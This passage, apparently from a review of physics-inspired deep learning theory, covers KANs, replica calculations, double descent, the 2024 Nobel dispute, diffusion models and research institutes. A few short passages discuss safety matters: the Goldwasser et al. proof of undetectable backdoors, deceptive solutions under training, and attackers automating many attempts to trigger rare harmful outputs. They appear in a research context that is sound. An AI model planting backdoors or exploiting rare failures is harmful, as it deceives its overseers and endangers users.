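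The linear rule works only while batches are well below the noise scale that McCandlish and colleagues measured. In their theory, the best learning rate grows almost in proportion to batch size for small batches and levels off for large ones. Adam, an optimizer used for many language models, rescales each step by the recent size of the gradients. In *On the SDEs and Scaling Rules for Adaptive Gradient Algorithms* (2022), Sadhika Malladi and colleagues derived a square-root rule for Adam, under which the learning rate doubles when the batch size quadruples.

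Of the four ideas, the idea that training samples solutions at a fixed temperature could do the most harm to safety research. If it were true, researchers could use free energy to predict whether training would favor an aligned solution over a deceptive one. Singular learning theory needs a version of this assumption to apply its results about Bayesian learners to ordinary training. Its estimates of the learning coefficient depend less on the assumption, because they use artificial noise added after training.

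### Kolmogorov–Arnold networks

Ziming Liu, Tegmark, Halverson and colleagues introduced these networks in *KAN* (2024). An ordinary network has an adjustable weight on each connection and a fixed function in each unit. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network, or KAN, has an adjustable curve on each connection, and its units only add. The design comes from a theorem that Andrey Kolmogorov and Vladimir Arnold proved in the 1950s. Any continuous function of n variables, each confined to a finite range, can be written as

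f(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ Φ_q(Σ φ_qp(x_p))

where the outer sum has 2n + 1 terms, the inner sum runs over the n variables, and every Φ and φ is a continuous function of one number. For example, xy equals ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)², which uses only sums and squares.

The theorem's inner functions can be too jagged for any practical curve to fit, and in 1989 Federico Girosi and Tomaso Poggio called the theorem irrelevant to neural networks for this reason. Liu and his coauthors acknowledged the problem. They used more layers than the theorem does and expected most functions in science to have a smooth, simple form. For functions that do, they showed that the typical error can fall as the fourth power of the number of segments in each curve, regardless of the number of inputs, which the theorem alone does not guarantee.

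*KAN: Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* reported that, in one test on a differential equation, a KAN had one-hundredth the squared error of an ordinary network with about 100 times as many parameters. On a knot theory problem, a KAN with about 200 parameters reached 81.6 percent accuracy, while an earlier DeepMind network with about 300,000 had reached 78 percent, but DeepMind had not been trying to make its network small. Users could also plot each curve in a KAN and, if it looked like a sine or a logarithm, replace it with the formula.

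Runpeng Yu, Weihao Yu and Xinchao Wang compared KANs with ordinary networks more carefully in *KAN or MLP: A Fairer Comparison* (2024), matching them by number of parameters or amount of computation. Ordinary networks generally did better on images, text, sound and standard machine-learning data, and KANs did better only at fitting formulas. When Yu and his coauthors gave an ordinary network the same kind of adjustable curve as its activation function, it matched or beat the KAN on formulas too, so the benefit came from the flexible curves rather than the arrangement that the theorem had inspired. KANs also forgot earlier tasks faster in these tests, although the original paper had suggested that they would forget less.

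In 2026 KANs remain mainly a tool for scientific problems, such as fitting formulas and solving differential equations. They have not replaced ordinary layers in the large language models whose designs are public. Of the cases in this section, KANs had the most direct connection to interpretability, because their inventors presented them as networks that people could read. People can read a KAN when the function has only a few inputs. But a single layer that joins 1,000 units to 1,000 others would have a million curves, and plotting them would not explain how they work together. Some researchers explored the idea, but interpretability and safety work on language models continued to focus on transformers.

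### A common pattern

Each of the four ideas depended on a convenient assumption: independent paths, a fixed set of bins, uniform noise or smooth inner functions. Physicists make such assumptions constantly, and they cause little trouble as long as people remember them. Choromanska's group was open about theirs, but the claim that "large networks have no bad minima" is easier to repeat without its conditions.

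Much of the early evidence consisted of resemblances that other mechanisms could also explain. Larger networks can give more consistent results without being spin glasses, and binned estimates of information can fall without noise causing compression. The most informative experiments changed one component at a time. Saxe's group replaced the activation function and removed the sampling noise, and Yu's group put the adjustable curves into an ordinary network. These controls needed little computing power, and the original researchers could have run similar ones.

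Other work has the same weaknesses. Mehta and Schwab's mapping holds even for random weights, the neural tangent kernel is exact only when features stay fixed, and some emergent jumps come from how performance is scored. By contrast, Amit and colleagues predicted a specific storage limit for Hopfield's network, which a simulation could have contradicted.

Safety researchers can also ask whether a theory's predictions would change if someone shuffled the training labels or hid a backdoor in the model. The spin-glass formula's predictions would not change, so it could not help anyone find the backdoor.

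## Disputes between physicists and machine learning researchers over rigor and credit

Researchers from different fields disagree about what evidence an idea like the spin-glass model needs. Learning theorists want a proof, applied machine learning researchers want a better benchmark score, and physicists will often accept an unproven calculation if it matches experiments.

### Three standards of evidence

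A typical theorem in learning theory gives a number of training examples that is enough for any source of data. For classification, according to van Erven (2026), in *Machine Learning Theory 2026*, that number is roughly

(V + ln(1/δ))/ε²

where ε is the acceptable gap between the learned classifier's error and the best possible, and δ is the acceptable chance of missing that target. V is the VC dimension, the largest number of points that the model can label in every possible way. For a linear classifier it equals the number of weights. With 1,000 weights, a gap of 1 percent and a 5 percent chance of failure, the formula gives about 10 million examples, before a constant factor that it leaves out.

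Physicists instead choose one simple source of data and calculate the average error. For example, the inputs may be random and the correct labels may come from another linear classifier. With N weights and a much larger number of examples n, the lowest achievable error is then about 0.44N/n, so a classifier with 1,000 weights needs about 44,000 examples to reach an error of 1 percent. Much of the difference comes from noise in the labels, which the theorem allows. Without noise, learning theorists can replace ε² with ε, and the two answers become similar. The physicists' calculation also gives the constant, but it applies only to the data they assumed.

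An applied researcher may need neither number, because it is often quicker to train two versions of a model and keep the better one. Csaba Szepesvári, a computer scientist at DeepMind, thought the field relied too heavily on this kind of trial and error. In a news story excerpted by Bownds (2018), he complained that a paper was more likely to be published for beating a benchmark than for explaining how an algorithm works.

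### The replica method

The replica method, which Amit and colleagues used to find the storage limit of Hopfield's network, shows how willing physicists are to work without a proof. They start from Z, the sum of e^(−E/T) over all states, because its logarithm gives the free energy. Random data make Z random, and a few unusual datasets can dominate its average. If Z is 1 for 99 datasets and a million for one more, the logarithm of the average is 9.2, but the average of the logarithm is 0.14, much closer to the typical value of 0. Physicists therefore want the average of ln Z.

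Averaging a logarithm is hard, while averaging Zⁿ is often possible when n is a whole number, because Zⁿ describes n copies, or replicas, of the system with the same random data. Physicists find a formula for this average at n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, then use it in

ln Z = lim (Zⁿ − 1)/n as n → 0

For example, if ln Z is Gaussian with mean 5 and variance 4, the average of Zⁿ is e^(5n + 2n²). Putting this into the limit gives 5, the correct mean of ln Z.

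The step from whole numbers to zero lacks a justification, because a formula can be right at every whole number and wrong in between. For example, adding sin(πn) to the formula would change nothing at any whole number n, but it would change the final answer by π. Physicists also let the system become infinitely large before n reaches zero, although the original problem requires the opposite order, and they have to guess how similar the replicas are to one another.

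The simplest guess, that every pair is equally similar, can fail badly. David Sherrington and Scott Kirkpatrick used it for a spin glass in 1975 and obtained a negative entropy at low temperatures, which is impossible for spins that can only point up or down. In 1979, Giorgio Parisi found a more complicated pattern of similarities, which changed the predicted lowest energy from about −0.798 to −0.763 per spin. Michel Talagrand proved Parisi's formula in 2006, building on a bound by Francesco Guerra. Talagrand's method was different from Parisi's, so his proof didn't justify the limit that Parisi had taken.

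### Gardner's capacity

In the late 1980s, the physicist Elizabeth Gardner applied the method to the perceptron, a single unit that classifies an input by the sign of a weighted sum. She asked what fraction of all possible weight settings would give P random patterns their randomly chosen labels. For a perceptron with N weights, this fraction shrinks to zero at P = 2N as N becomes large, so the capacity is two patterns per weight.

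The engineer Thomas Cover had already proved this limit in 1965, by counting how many ways a flat surface can divide a set of points. His formula also covers finite perceptrons:

| Weights | Chance of storing 1.8 patterns per weight | Chance of storing 2.2 patterns per weight |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 9% |
| 1,000 | over 99.999% | about 0.001% |

Gardner's method could be used on problems that Cover's counting could not solve, such as finding the capacity when each weighted sum must exceed zero by a set margin. If that margin equals the sum's typical random size, the capacity falls to about 0.52 patterns per weight. Mariya Shcherbina and Brunello Tirozzi proved Gardner's formula for such margins in 2003.

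The method was less reliable for perceptrons whose weights can only be +1 or −1. The simplest guess about the replicas gave a capacity of 1.27 patterns per weight. But the capacity cannot exceed 1, because N such weights have only 2^N settings and each random label rules out, on average, half of those that remain. Werner Krauth and Marc Mézard corrected the figure to about 0.83 in 1989. Mathematicians proved a matching lower bound in 2018 and a matching upper bound in 2024, each subject to a condition that they had checked only numerically.

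Jean Barbier and four coauthors from physics and mathematics proved a broader set of replica predictions in *Optimal errors and phase transitions in high-dimensional generalized linear models* (2019). One prediction concerns a perceptron that learns the weights of a second perceptron, each +1 or −1, from the second perceptron's outputs. About 1.25 examples per weight are enough in principle to identify the weights, but the fast algorithm they studied needs about 1.49. The proof assumes that the inputs are random and independent and that the learner uses the correct model of how the labels are generated.

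Given this record, physicists had good reason to trust the method, provided they checked it against simulations and simple limits, such as a maximum of one bit per binary weight. But the proofs confirm their calculations only for idealized models, and a proof cannot establish whether those models resemble a language model.

### The alchemy exchange

Ali Rahimi of Google and Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, won an award at the NIPS machine learning conference in December 2017 for an earlier paper on random features. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy because nobody understood why many of its techniques worked well.

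Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, called Rahimi's criticism insulting and wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that inventions usually come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. He also thought the criticism was dangerous, because researchers had abandoned neural networks for more than ten years partly over the lack of a guarantee that training would converge, even though the networks worked. He compared limiting research to methods with a good theory to looking for lost keys under a streetlight when you know you dropped them somewhere else.

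In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi agreed that trial and error was valuable and said that mathematics for its own sake would not help. He wanted simple experiments and simple theorems from which newcomers could learn what experienced researchers knew by intuition. In *An Addendum to Alchemy*, Recht (2017) explained that he and Rahimi cared more about better experiments than about more theory, and that their model was the experimental physicist. The addendum also corrected the talk's account of one alleged failure of gradient descent, which was caused by a software bug that rounded a setting from 0.999 to 1 and led to divisions by zero.

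LeCun was right about the history, but that history is a weak argument against controlled experiments, which are compatible with rapid invention. He had coauthored the spin-glass papers and was not hostile to physics. Rahimi and LeCun disagreed mainly about whether the field was neglecting explanation and what tone was acceptable in saying so.

The physicist Lenka Zdeborová made a similar case for explanation in *Understanding deep learning is also a job for physicists* (2020). She asked readers to imagine a physics problem that only two groups worked on: mathematical physicists who insisted on full proofs and industrial researchers who had to deliver a product. Few people would be left to run experiments purely to understand nature, or to explain the results with sound but unproven theory. She thought deep learning was in roughly this position.

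Zdeborová also said that a theory must cover the network's architecture, the training algorithm and the structure of the data. The early physics work fell short of this standard because Gardner and her contemporaries studied random data and networks of at most two layers, and did not solve the dynamics of gradient-based training. Zdeborová's argument is stronger as a defense of physicists' methods than as a claim that the work needs physicists, since Rahimi and Recht were asking computer scientists to work in much the same way.

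### Reinvention in both directions

When two fields study the same problem in different terms, researchers are likely to rediscover each other's results. The best-known case is double descent, in which a model's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the model grows. Mikhail Belkin and colleagues named it in 2019. The error peaks at about the size where the model can first fit every training example exactly. At that size there may be only one exact fit, and it often needs extreme weights to reproduce the noise in the data. A larger model has many exact fits, and training can produce one with small weights.

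Double descent doesn't require a neural network. In *Double Descent*, Trefethen (2026) fitted polynomials of increasing degree to 51 samples of a smooth curve, and the error rose and fell as it does in neural networks. He dates the first half of this pattern to 1901.

Around 1990, Manfred Opper, Wolfgang Kinzel and other physicists found the same peak by changing the number of examples while keeping the network's size fixed. For a linear model with 100 weights, independent Gaussian inputs and a noise variance one quarter of the signal's, the expected squared error, not counting noise in the new labels, is:

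| Training examples | Squared error |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.76 |
| 90 | 2.60 |
| 110 | 2.78 |
| 200 | 0.25 |

Going from 50 examples to 90 makes this model much worse. Anders Krogh and John Hertz analyzed the noisy linear case in the early 1990s and showed that weight decay suppresses the peak in error. Later researchers could have taken this remedy directly from their work.

Loog, Viering and colleagues (2020) reminded readers of this earlier research in *A brief prehistory of double descent*, a letter about Belkin's paper. Specialists in pattern recognition had also studied the peak in the 1990s, so the credit does not belong to physicists alone. Belkin's group added the connection between the peak and the success of very large networks, and found the same curve in several kinds of model. But the new name made the older work harder to find. *Understanding "Deep Double Descent"*,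 a post for AI safety readers, credits Belkin and colleagues with discovering the phenomenon.

Physicists have repeated other people's work too. In 2007, Andrea Caponnetto and Ernesto De Vito proved that the best guaranteed rate at which the error of kernel regression falls with noisy labels is n^(−c/(1+c)), where n is the number of examples. The value of c depends on how quickly the variance of the kernel's modes falls off and how much of the target lies in the low-variance modes. In 2019, Stefano Spigler, Mario Geiger and Matthieu Wyart, physicists in Lausanne, derived power laws from similar quantities. Maloney, Roberts and Sully also did this in their model of scaling laws.

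Without noise, the error falls faster, as n^(−c). If c is 2, ten times as much data cuts the error 100-fold without noise but only about 4.6-fold with it. Hugo Cui, Bruno Loureiro, Florent Krzakala and Zdeborová reconciled the two rates in 2021 by showing that when the noise is weak, the error first falls at the fast rate and then switches to the slow one. The physicists had rediscovered part of a known theory but also worked out when each rate applies.

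### Publishing and citation

Some of these omissions come from how the fields publish. Machine learning researchers present their main results at conferences with fixed deadlines, while Gardner's papers appeared in physics journals that few computer scientists read. The vocabulary also differs. Physicists use "capacity" for the number of patterns a network can store, while learning theorists use it for the variety of functions a model can represent. Similarly, a search for "double descent" won't find papers from 1990 that described the effect in other terms.

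Simon and colleagues warn newcomers that conference reviewers tend to reward technical complexity and undervalue simple results. They also describe pressure to add an engineering benefit to scientific papers, and think doing so usually weakens the science without changing practice. Physicists have tried to bring the two literatures together, and Zdeborová mentions a physics journal's collection of statistical physics articles that leading machine learning conferences had accepted.

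### Typical behavior and the worst case

The dispute about rigor matters most for safety, because physicists usually calculate typical behavior while alignment researchers often worry about exceptions. The replica method is designed to ignore the one dataset in 100 with an enormous Z, which is sensible for predicting an ordinary experiment. But if a harmful request succeeds once in 100,000 attempts, an attacker who automates 100,000 independent attempts has a 63 percent chance of at least one success, even though a single user will almost never see one.

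Supporters of typical-case theory reply that worst-case theory explains too little. Zdeborová points out that training even a simple network is computationally prohibitive for the hardest possible data. Training works in practice, so it must depend on some property of real data that a theory of all datasets leaves out. Huang and Deng say that worst-case guarantees often fail to explain how large networks behave in practice. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of average behavior to rigorous worst-case bounds, but this preference is in tension with their aim of providing rigorous foundations for safety work.

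Cryptographers have shown that typical behavior can be misleading. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), by Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues, proves that a dishonest developer can plant a backdoor in a network trained with random features, the method for which Rahimi and Recht won their award. The developer tampers only with the random numbers, and the resulting weights look like a typical random sample. If a standard cryptographic assumption holds, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even with access to every weight. The proof covers simple networks rather than language models, but it rules out any general argument that a network is safe because its statistics look normal.

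Physicists can also study worst cases, if they specify what is random and what an adversary controls. Kasimir Tanner, Matteo Vilucchio, Loureiro and Krzakala studied linear classifiers this way in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training* (2025). Their training data are random, but an attacker may change each input in the most damaging way within a fixed limit. They calculated how much accuracy a classifier must lose to resist the attacks, and found that it can protect some directions in the data without losing accuracy.

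Other researchers have tried to predict rare failures from more ordinary measurements. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Erik Jones, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic, including Kaplan, estimated the probability that each of many test prompts would produce a harmful answer. The highest probabilities grew in a regular way with the number of prompts, so the researchers could forecast the risk for up to 1,000 times as many. This method resembles a scaling law. The forecasts depend on future prompts resembling the test prompts, but an attacker has every reason to use different ones.

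Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center studied still rarer events in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2025). Their most successful methods used importance sampling, which physicists have long applied to rare events. The program draws inputs likely to cause the event more often than they would normally occur, then gives them less weight to compensate. An input drawn 1,000 times too often counts as one thousandth each time. This worked better than ordinary sampling on small transformers, but the researchers had to specify the distribution of inputs in advance.

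In their work on scale-aware interpretability, Greenspan and colleagues aim for a stronger result, a limit on how much the discarded details of a network could ever change its behavior. They note that physicists can prove such a separation between large and small scales for some idealized systems but have only experimental support for it in others. Experimental support is normally enough for a material, because nobody is searching for an arrangement of its atoms that violates the separation.

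## The 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics and whether AI is physics

On 8 October 2024, John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won the Nobel Prize in Physics "for foundational discoveries and inventions that enable machine learning with artificial neural networks." The award brought the question of what physics contributed to AI to a much wider public. In its press release, *They trained artificial neural networks using physics* (2024), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences credited them with using "tools from physics". They shared the prize of 11 million Swedish kronor equally.

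### The committee's argument

The Nobel Committee for Physics' *Scientific Background to the Nobel Prize in Physics 2024* (2024) bases its case for Hopfield mainly on two equations in his 1982 paper. The weighted sum that each unit receives has the same form as the molecular field, which the physicist Pierre Weiss used to explain how atoms align in a magnet. The network's energy has the same form as a magnet's energy. In 1984 Hopfield replaced the two-valued units with continuous ones that obeyed the equations of an electronic circuit, and the memory still worked. He and David Tank then encoded optimization problems in the weights of such circuits and used the circuits to look for good solutions.

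The committee cites Hinton's work on the Boltzmann machine and its restricted version. It also describes how useful neural networks have become to physicists, for example in searching for the Higgs boson and imaging the Milky Way with neutrinos. Usefulness to physicists is a weaker argument that AI is physics, because physicists use many tools that nobody counts as physics.

Alfred Nobel's will allows the physics prize to go to an invention as well as a discovery, so the laureates did not need to have found a new law of nature. But the invention still has to belong to physics, and critics doubted that theirs did.

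### Where today's networks come from

Few current AI systems contain either of the honored models. Nearly all learn by backpropagation, an efficient way to calculate how the loss depends on every weight. Suppose a network multiplies its input by a weight of 2 and then by a weight of 3. An input of 1 gives an output of 6. If the target is 5 and the loss is half the squared error, the loss rises at a rate of 1 as the output increases. The second weight multiplies a value of 2, so its gradient is 1 × 2 = 2. For the first weight, the program carries the error back through the second weight and multiplies by the input, which gives a gradient of 1 × 3 × 1 = 3.

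Every layer reuses the result from the layer above it, so one backward pass finds all the gradients with about twice the work of computing the output. Testing each weight separately would take a billion extra runs for a network with a billion weights.

Backpropagation applies the chain rule from calculus and does not come from physics. The committee says David Rumelhart, Hinton and Ronald Williams "reinvented" it in 1986, and cites earlier work by Seppo Linnainmaa and Paul Werbos. It credits the 1986 paper with showing that the method could train networks with hidden layers to solve problems that networks without them cannot. Convolutional networks, long the standard design for images, go back to Kunihiko Fukushima's neocognitron, which drew on biological research into vision.

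The restricted Boltzmann machine helped revive deep learning, but other methods replaced it. Hopfield's network has a closer mathematical link to current models. In 2016 he and Dmitry Krotov changed its energy function so that it could store many more patterns. Hubert Ramsauer and colleagues showed in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need* (2020) that one recall step in a further variant is the same calculation as attention in a transformer. That step compares the current state with every stored pattern and returns an average dominated by the best matches. The equivalence may help explain attention, but researchers at Google had introduced the transformer in 2017 without deriving it from Hopfield's network.

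In *Nobel Prize 2024* (Europhysics News, 2024), the physicist Marc Mézard distinguishes energy-based models from the feedforward networks behind recent applications, but sees "deep conceptual links" between them. These links are much stronger in the theory of learning than in the methods engineers use to train language models.

### Reactions to the prize

Scientific American's *AI Comes to the Nobels* collected early reactions. Giorgio Parisi, who shared the 2021 physics prize, thought the award should continue to spread to new areas because "physics is becoming wider and wider." Matt Strassler, a theoretical physicist at Harvard, said the research belonged to physics, mathematics, computer science and neuroscience alike. In the full title of their letter to *Nature*, *Was the Nobel prize for physics?*, Szell, Ma and Sinatra (2024) answered yes and added "not that it matters". An editorial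 in *Physics World* suggested that physicists would have complained of being overlooked if the two laureates had won the medicine prize instead.

Other physicists were dismayed. The astrophysicist Jonathan Pritchard found it "hard to see that this is a physics discovery." Sabine Hossenfelder said the research belonged to computer science and regretted that physics had lost its one day a year of public attention. *A Nobel prize in physics for something that is not physics* (2024), a blog post from Case Western Reserve University, argues that if using equations from physics made machine learning physics, all of chemistry would be applied atomic physics, because molecules consist of atoms.

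Hopfield had met this reaction before. *This is not physics!* (2024), a blog post that defends the award, repeats the physicist Sara Solla's story about Hopfield's 1983 talk to the American Physical Society. His colleagues found it very interesting, but added, "It's not physics, is it?" The post also lists Hopfield's physics prizes and his presidency of the society, which show that he is a physicist but don't settle whether the network is physics.

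The dispute did not divide neatly by profession, since some computer scientists also questioned the category. Andrew Lensen, an AI researcher quoted in *That's cool, but is it physics?* (2024), was glad to see Hopfield and Hinton honored but confused that the prize was for physics. He thought it more accurate to say that physics research may have inspired their methods. Graham Taylor, a computer scientist and former student of Hinton's, told Physics Today that both models settle into low-energy states, as physical systems do, and that this links the two fields.

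### Schmidhuber's priority claims

Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist known for his work on recurrent networks, had a more serious complaint. In March 2025 he replied to Bradford's *IAIFI Research Panel* (2025), an announcement of a discussion about the award, by calling it "a Nobel Prize for plagiarism." His main claims were:

- Shun-ichi Amari published a network in 1972 that stored patterns in its weights as correlations and recalled them from similar patterns. Hopfield published essentially the same network ten years later without citing that paper, although he cited Amari's later work on another topic.
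- Alexey Ivakhnenko and Valentin Lapa trained deep networks in Ukraine in 1965, and Amari trained networks with hidden layers by stochastic gradient descent in 1967 and 1968. Hinton and his coauthors did not cite this work in the Boltzmann machine paper or in later surveys.
- Modern AI depends on backpropagation, and neither honored model matters for it.

The committee's document cites Amari's 1972 paper, but only in a group of six references, and never names him in the text. It doesn't mention Ivakhnenko. Schmidhuber's complaint about missing credit is fair on these points.

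Schmidhuber accepts that Hopfield added an analysis of storage capacity and an energy function for updating one unit at a time, but thinks the difference from Amari's simultaneous updates hardly matters in practice. It does matter for the theory, because simultaneous updates can keep a network from settling. For example, if two units joined by a weight of +1 have values +1 and −1 and update together, each copies the other, and they swap values forever. If they update in turn, the first copies the second and the network settles. Hopfield's energy argument guarantees that any network with symmetric weights will settle when its units update one at a time, and it allowed Amit and colleagues to calculate the storage limit.

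"Plagiarism" is also a strong word for a missing citation. Schmidhuber concedes that it may have been partly unintentional, and he offers no evidence that Hopfield copied the 1972 paper. *This is not physics!* points out that Hopfield cited Amari, and its author knew of no case where Amari himself had claimed priority. That does not fully answer Schmidhuber, who objects to the omission of a particular paper.

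Before the prize, Yann LeCun had told Analytics India Magazine that Schmidhuber wanted whoever had "the germ of an idea" to get credit for everything that followed. Schmidhuber answered that science settles such disputes by publication dates. The same magazine reported in *Geoff Hinton Agrees That He Didn't Invent Backpropagation* that Hinton had conceded this point.

Stephen Grossberg, a pioneer of mathematical models of the brain, made a rival claim in *Some scientific history that I experienced relevant to the recent Nobel Prizes*. He said he had published the continuous model years before Hopfield's 1984 paper, and that he and Michael Cohen had published an energy-like function for it in 1983. Solla replied that the journal received the Cohen–Grossberg paper in August 1982, months after Hopfield's first paper had appeared. Grossberg said they had tried to submit it to another journal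 in 1980, but that journal closed. Solla also pointed out that Hinton's prize was for the Boltzmann machine, so complaints about who invented backpropagation don't apply to it.

Even if Amari received the credit, physics would still be part of the network's history. Schmidhuber himself traces its structure to the Ising model of magnets from the 1920s.

### From spreading dye to image generators

The diffusion model, the basis of many image generators, is a clearer case of physics leading to working technology. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, Surya Ganguli and two colleagues introduced it in *Deep Unsupervised Learning using Nonequilibrium Thermodynamics* (2015). In his lecture slides, Ganguli compares the idea to a drop of dye in water. Diffusion spreads the dye until its original shape is lost. A network that learned to reverse each small step could start from uniform color and recover the shape.

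For an image, the program adds random noise to every pixel:

xₜ = √(1 − β) xₜ₋₁ + √β ε

where xₜ is the pixel's value after t steps, ε is a Gaussian random number with variance 1, and β is a small constant. The first factor shrinks the image slightly so that the total variance stays the same. In practice β usually changes from step to step.

Removing the noise requires knowledge of what images look like. Suppose the data consist of a single pixel that is equally likely to be +1 or −1. If a is the remaining weight on the original value and σ² is the variance of the accumulated noise, the best guess of the original from a noisy value x is tanh(ax/σ²). With β = 0.01 and x = 0.5:

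| Steps of noise | Weight on the original | Typical size of the noise | Best guess of the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 1.00 |
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 500 | 0.08 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

After 500 steps, the best guess is close to zero, the average of the two possible values. For the same reason, jumping straight from noise to a finished picture would produce a blurred average of everything in the training data. The program instead moves a small step toward the guess, adds a little fresh noise, and guesses again. As the noise shrinks, the guess approaches one of the possible values.

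No formula gives the best guess for photographs, so a neural network learns it. In the version that Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel published in 2020, each training example is an image with a random amount of noise added, and the network predicts the noise. The loss is the squared error of that prediction.

Physics supplied mathematics as well as the picture of the dye. When the steps of a diffusion process are small, its reverse also consists of small Gaussian steps, so the network only has to learn their average and, in some versions, their spread. The network in the 2015 paper learned to match the backward path to the forward one. The bound used in training becomes exact when the process is infinitely slow, like an ideal thermodynamic process that wastes no work.

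Diffusion models also avoid the main weakness of the Boltzmann machine. A model that must reach equilibrium can get stuck producing one kind of image, and the time it takes to move to another kind grows exponentially with the height of the energy barrier between them. A barrier of 10 in units of the temperature multiplies the wait by about 22,000, and a barrier of 20 by about 500 million. A diffusion model is instead trained to reach the target distribution in a fixed number of steps.

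Ganguli lists DALL-E 2, Midjourney, Imagen and Stable Diffusion as results of this line of work. These image generators also needed backpropagation, better network designs, large collections of captioned images, and a way to control the image with text, none of which came from thermodynamics. Yang Song and Stefano Ermon reached a closely related method in 2019 from a statistical technique called score matching, so computer scientists might have arrived at similar generators without the physics. Still, Ho and his coauthors built directly on the 2015 model, and the link from physics to these generators is easier to trace than the link from the prize-winning work to any large language model.

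### Three meanings of "AI is physics"

People who argue about whether AI is physics may be arguing about where AI's ideas came from, how researchers study it, or what kind of thing it is.

Central ideas in Hopfield networks, Boltzmann machines and diffusion models came from physics, but those behind backpropagation and the transformer did not. Physics therefore contributed less to chatbots, which are usually built on transformers, than to image generators, which often use diffusion models.

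Physics has a stronger claim to AI as a way of studying it. Lenka Zdeborová told Scientific American that "we need the way of thinking we have in physics to study machine learning." Simon and colleagues, who proposed learning mechanics, think deep learning theory has changed from a mathematical study of what is possible into a scientific effort to explain what networks do. Scaling laws and infinite-width limits support this view. But physicists have also applied statistical mechanics to traffic and financial markets without making either one part of physics.

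The claim that a neural network is an object of physics is the hardest to defend. A network runs on physical chips, but it gives nearly the same answers on any chip that does the arithmetic correctly. Physicists usually have to infer nature's equations from measurements, whereas developers write a network's "equations of motion", as Simon and colleagues call them, and can change them at will. People who define physics by its approach, as Hopfield does, can still include neural networks, while those who define it by its subject matter will probably agree with Hossenfelder. More experiments would not settle this disagreement, because the two sides can agree on every fact about networks.

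Some computing machines are physical systems of the kind physicists ordinarily study. Ganguli studies one in which pulses of light act as spins and settle toward a low-energy arrangement. In a simplified model of this machine, slowly raising the laser power brought it close to the lowest energy of the spin glass that Parisi solved. The light's physical behavior carries out the computation, so a physicist who studies the machine is studying both the physics and the computation.

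### The laureates' warnings and the prize's effects

Both laureates used the attention to warn about AI. Hinton said at the announcement that its influence would likely be comparable to that of the Industrial Revolution, and that he worried about systems that might get out of control. At the Nobel banquet in December, he spoke of AI's use in surveillance and fraud, of new viruses and weapons, and of the longer-term danger from machines more intelligent than people, and he called for urgent research on how to keep control of them.

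Hopfield said that, as a physicist, he was unnerved by a technology whose limits nobody understood. His concern was close to his scientific work, because some of the collective properties that emerge in a large system may be unwanted. That possibility is a reason to study such systems carefully, but it does not establish how likely a disaster is. Hinton's warning does not follow from the Boltzmann machine either. The prize gave both men a larger audience but added no evidence for their forecasts.

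The prize's effect on recruitment and funding is hard to separate from the other things drawing people into AI. Kaplan and McCandlish had moved years earlier, and Yao started at Anthropic one week before the announcement. TMTPost's 2026 account of physicists in AI mentions the prize as a surprise but gives other reasons for individual moves. A convincing test would compare applications and grants in the physics of learning with those in nearby fields, before and after October 2024, and account for the boom that followed ChatGPT's release in late 2022.

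## Institutes and programs for the physics of learning

Several institutes paid physicists to study neural networks before the 2024 prize, and more have opened since. The university programs mostly study AI as basic science. A smaller group of nonprofits wants to use the same methods to make AI safe, and much of its money has come from one foundation.

### University programs

The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched the Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI) in 2020. According to MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute*, a five-year renewal in 2026 raised its budget from $4 million to $4.98 million a year. MIT runs the institute with Harvard, Northeastern and Tufts, and Boston University is joining them. The physicist Jesse Thaler directs it, and Mike Williams is standing in while Thaler is on sabbatical.

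Much of IAIFI's work applies AI to physics. Its researchers use neural networks to handle collision data from the Large Hadron Collider in real time, to model quarks and gluons, and to make the gravitational-wave detector LIGO more sensitive. They also build symmetries and other physical knowledge into new network designs. In its second phase, the institute wants to do more "physics of AI", its term for using physical reasoning to understand and improve AI. IAIFI counts more than 300 peer-reviewed papers so far across all of these activities.

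Many young physicists want this training. Nearly 600 people applied for about 100 places at IAIFI's 2026 summer school for doctoral students. Eight postdoctoral researchers have completed the institute's fellowship. Three became professors, and others joined AI companies or startups.

The Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation focuses more directly on how networks work. The Simons Foundation, a private charity that funds mathematics and basic science, launched it in August 2025 with Surya Ganguli as director. The collaboration aims to find the principles of learning by treating AI as a complex physical system, according to the Pehlevan Group's *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation* (2025). The Simons Foundation lists 17 members, including Bahri, Barkeshli, Halverson, Krzakala, LeCun, Maloney, Wyart and Zdeborová. OneNeuro (2025),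 a neuroscience initiative at Johns Hopkins, counts 22 principal investigators.

Simons collaborations receive up to $2 million a year for four years, with a possible three-year extension. Split evenly among 17 members, that is less than $120,000 a year each, including university overhead, or roughly the cost of one postdoc. The collaboration therefore adds people and meetings to existing research groups.

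The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics (KITP) in Santa Barbara has planned several shorter programs on learning, which bring researchers together for a few days or weeks. KITP's *Deep Learning from the Perspective of Physics and Neuroscience* explains that one program focused on the brain because a deep network in neuroscience can also be a model of the mechanism, while in most sciences it is just a flexible formula for fitting data. KITP's *Statistical Physics & Neurobiology of Learning in High-Level Cognition* describes a program on how reasoning and planning develop, with Andrew Saxe and Stefano Sarao Mannelli among the coordinators and Haim Sompolinsky as an adviser.

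The Aspen Center for Physics in Colorado held a winter conference on theoretical physics for machine learning in 2019. In 2022 Krzakala and Zdeborová organized a summer school on statistical physics and machine learning at Les Houches in the French Alps, where Bahri and Hanin taught the theory of very wide networks. The field has few textbooks, so lecture notes from such schools often become the standard introduction.

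### NTT's physics of AI group

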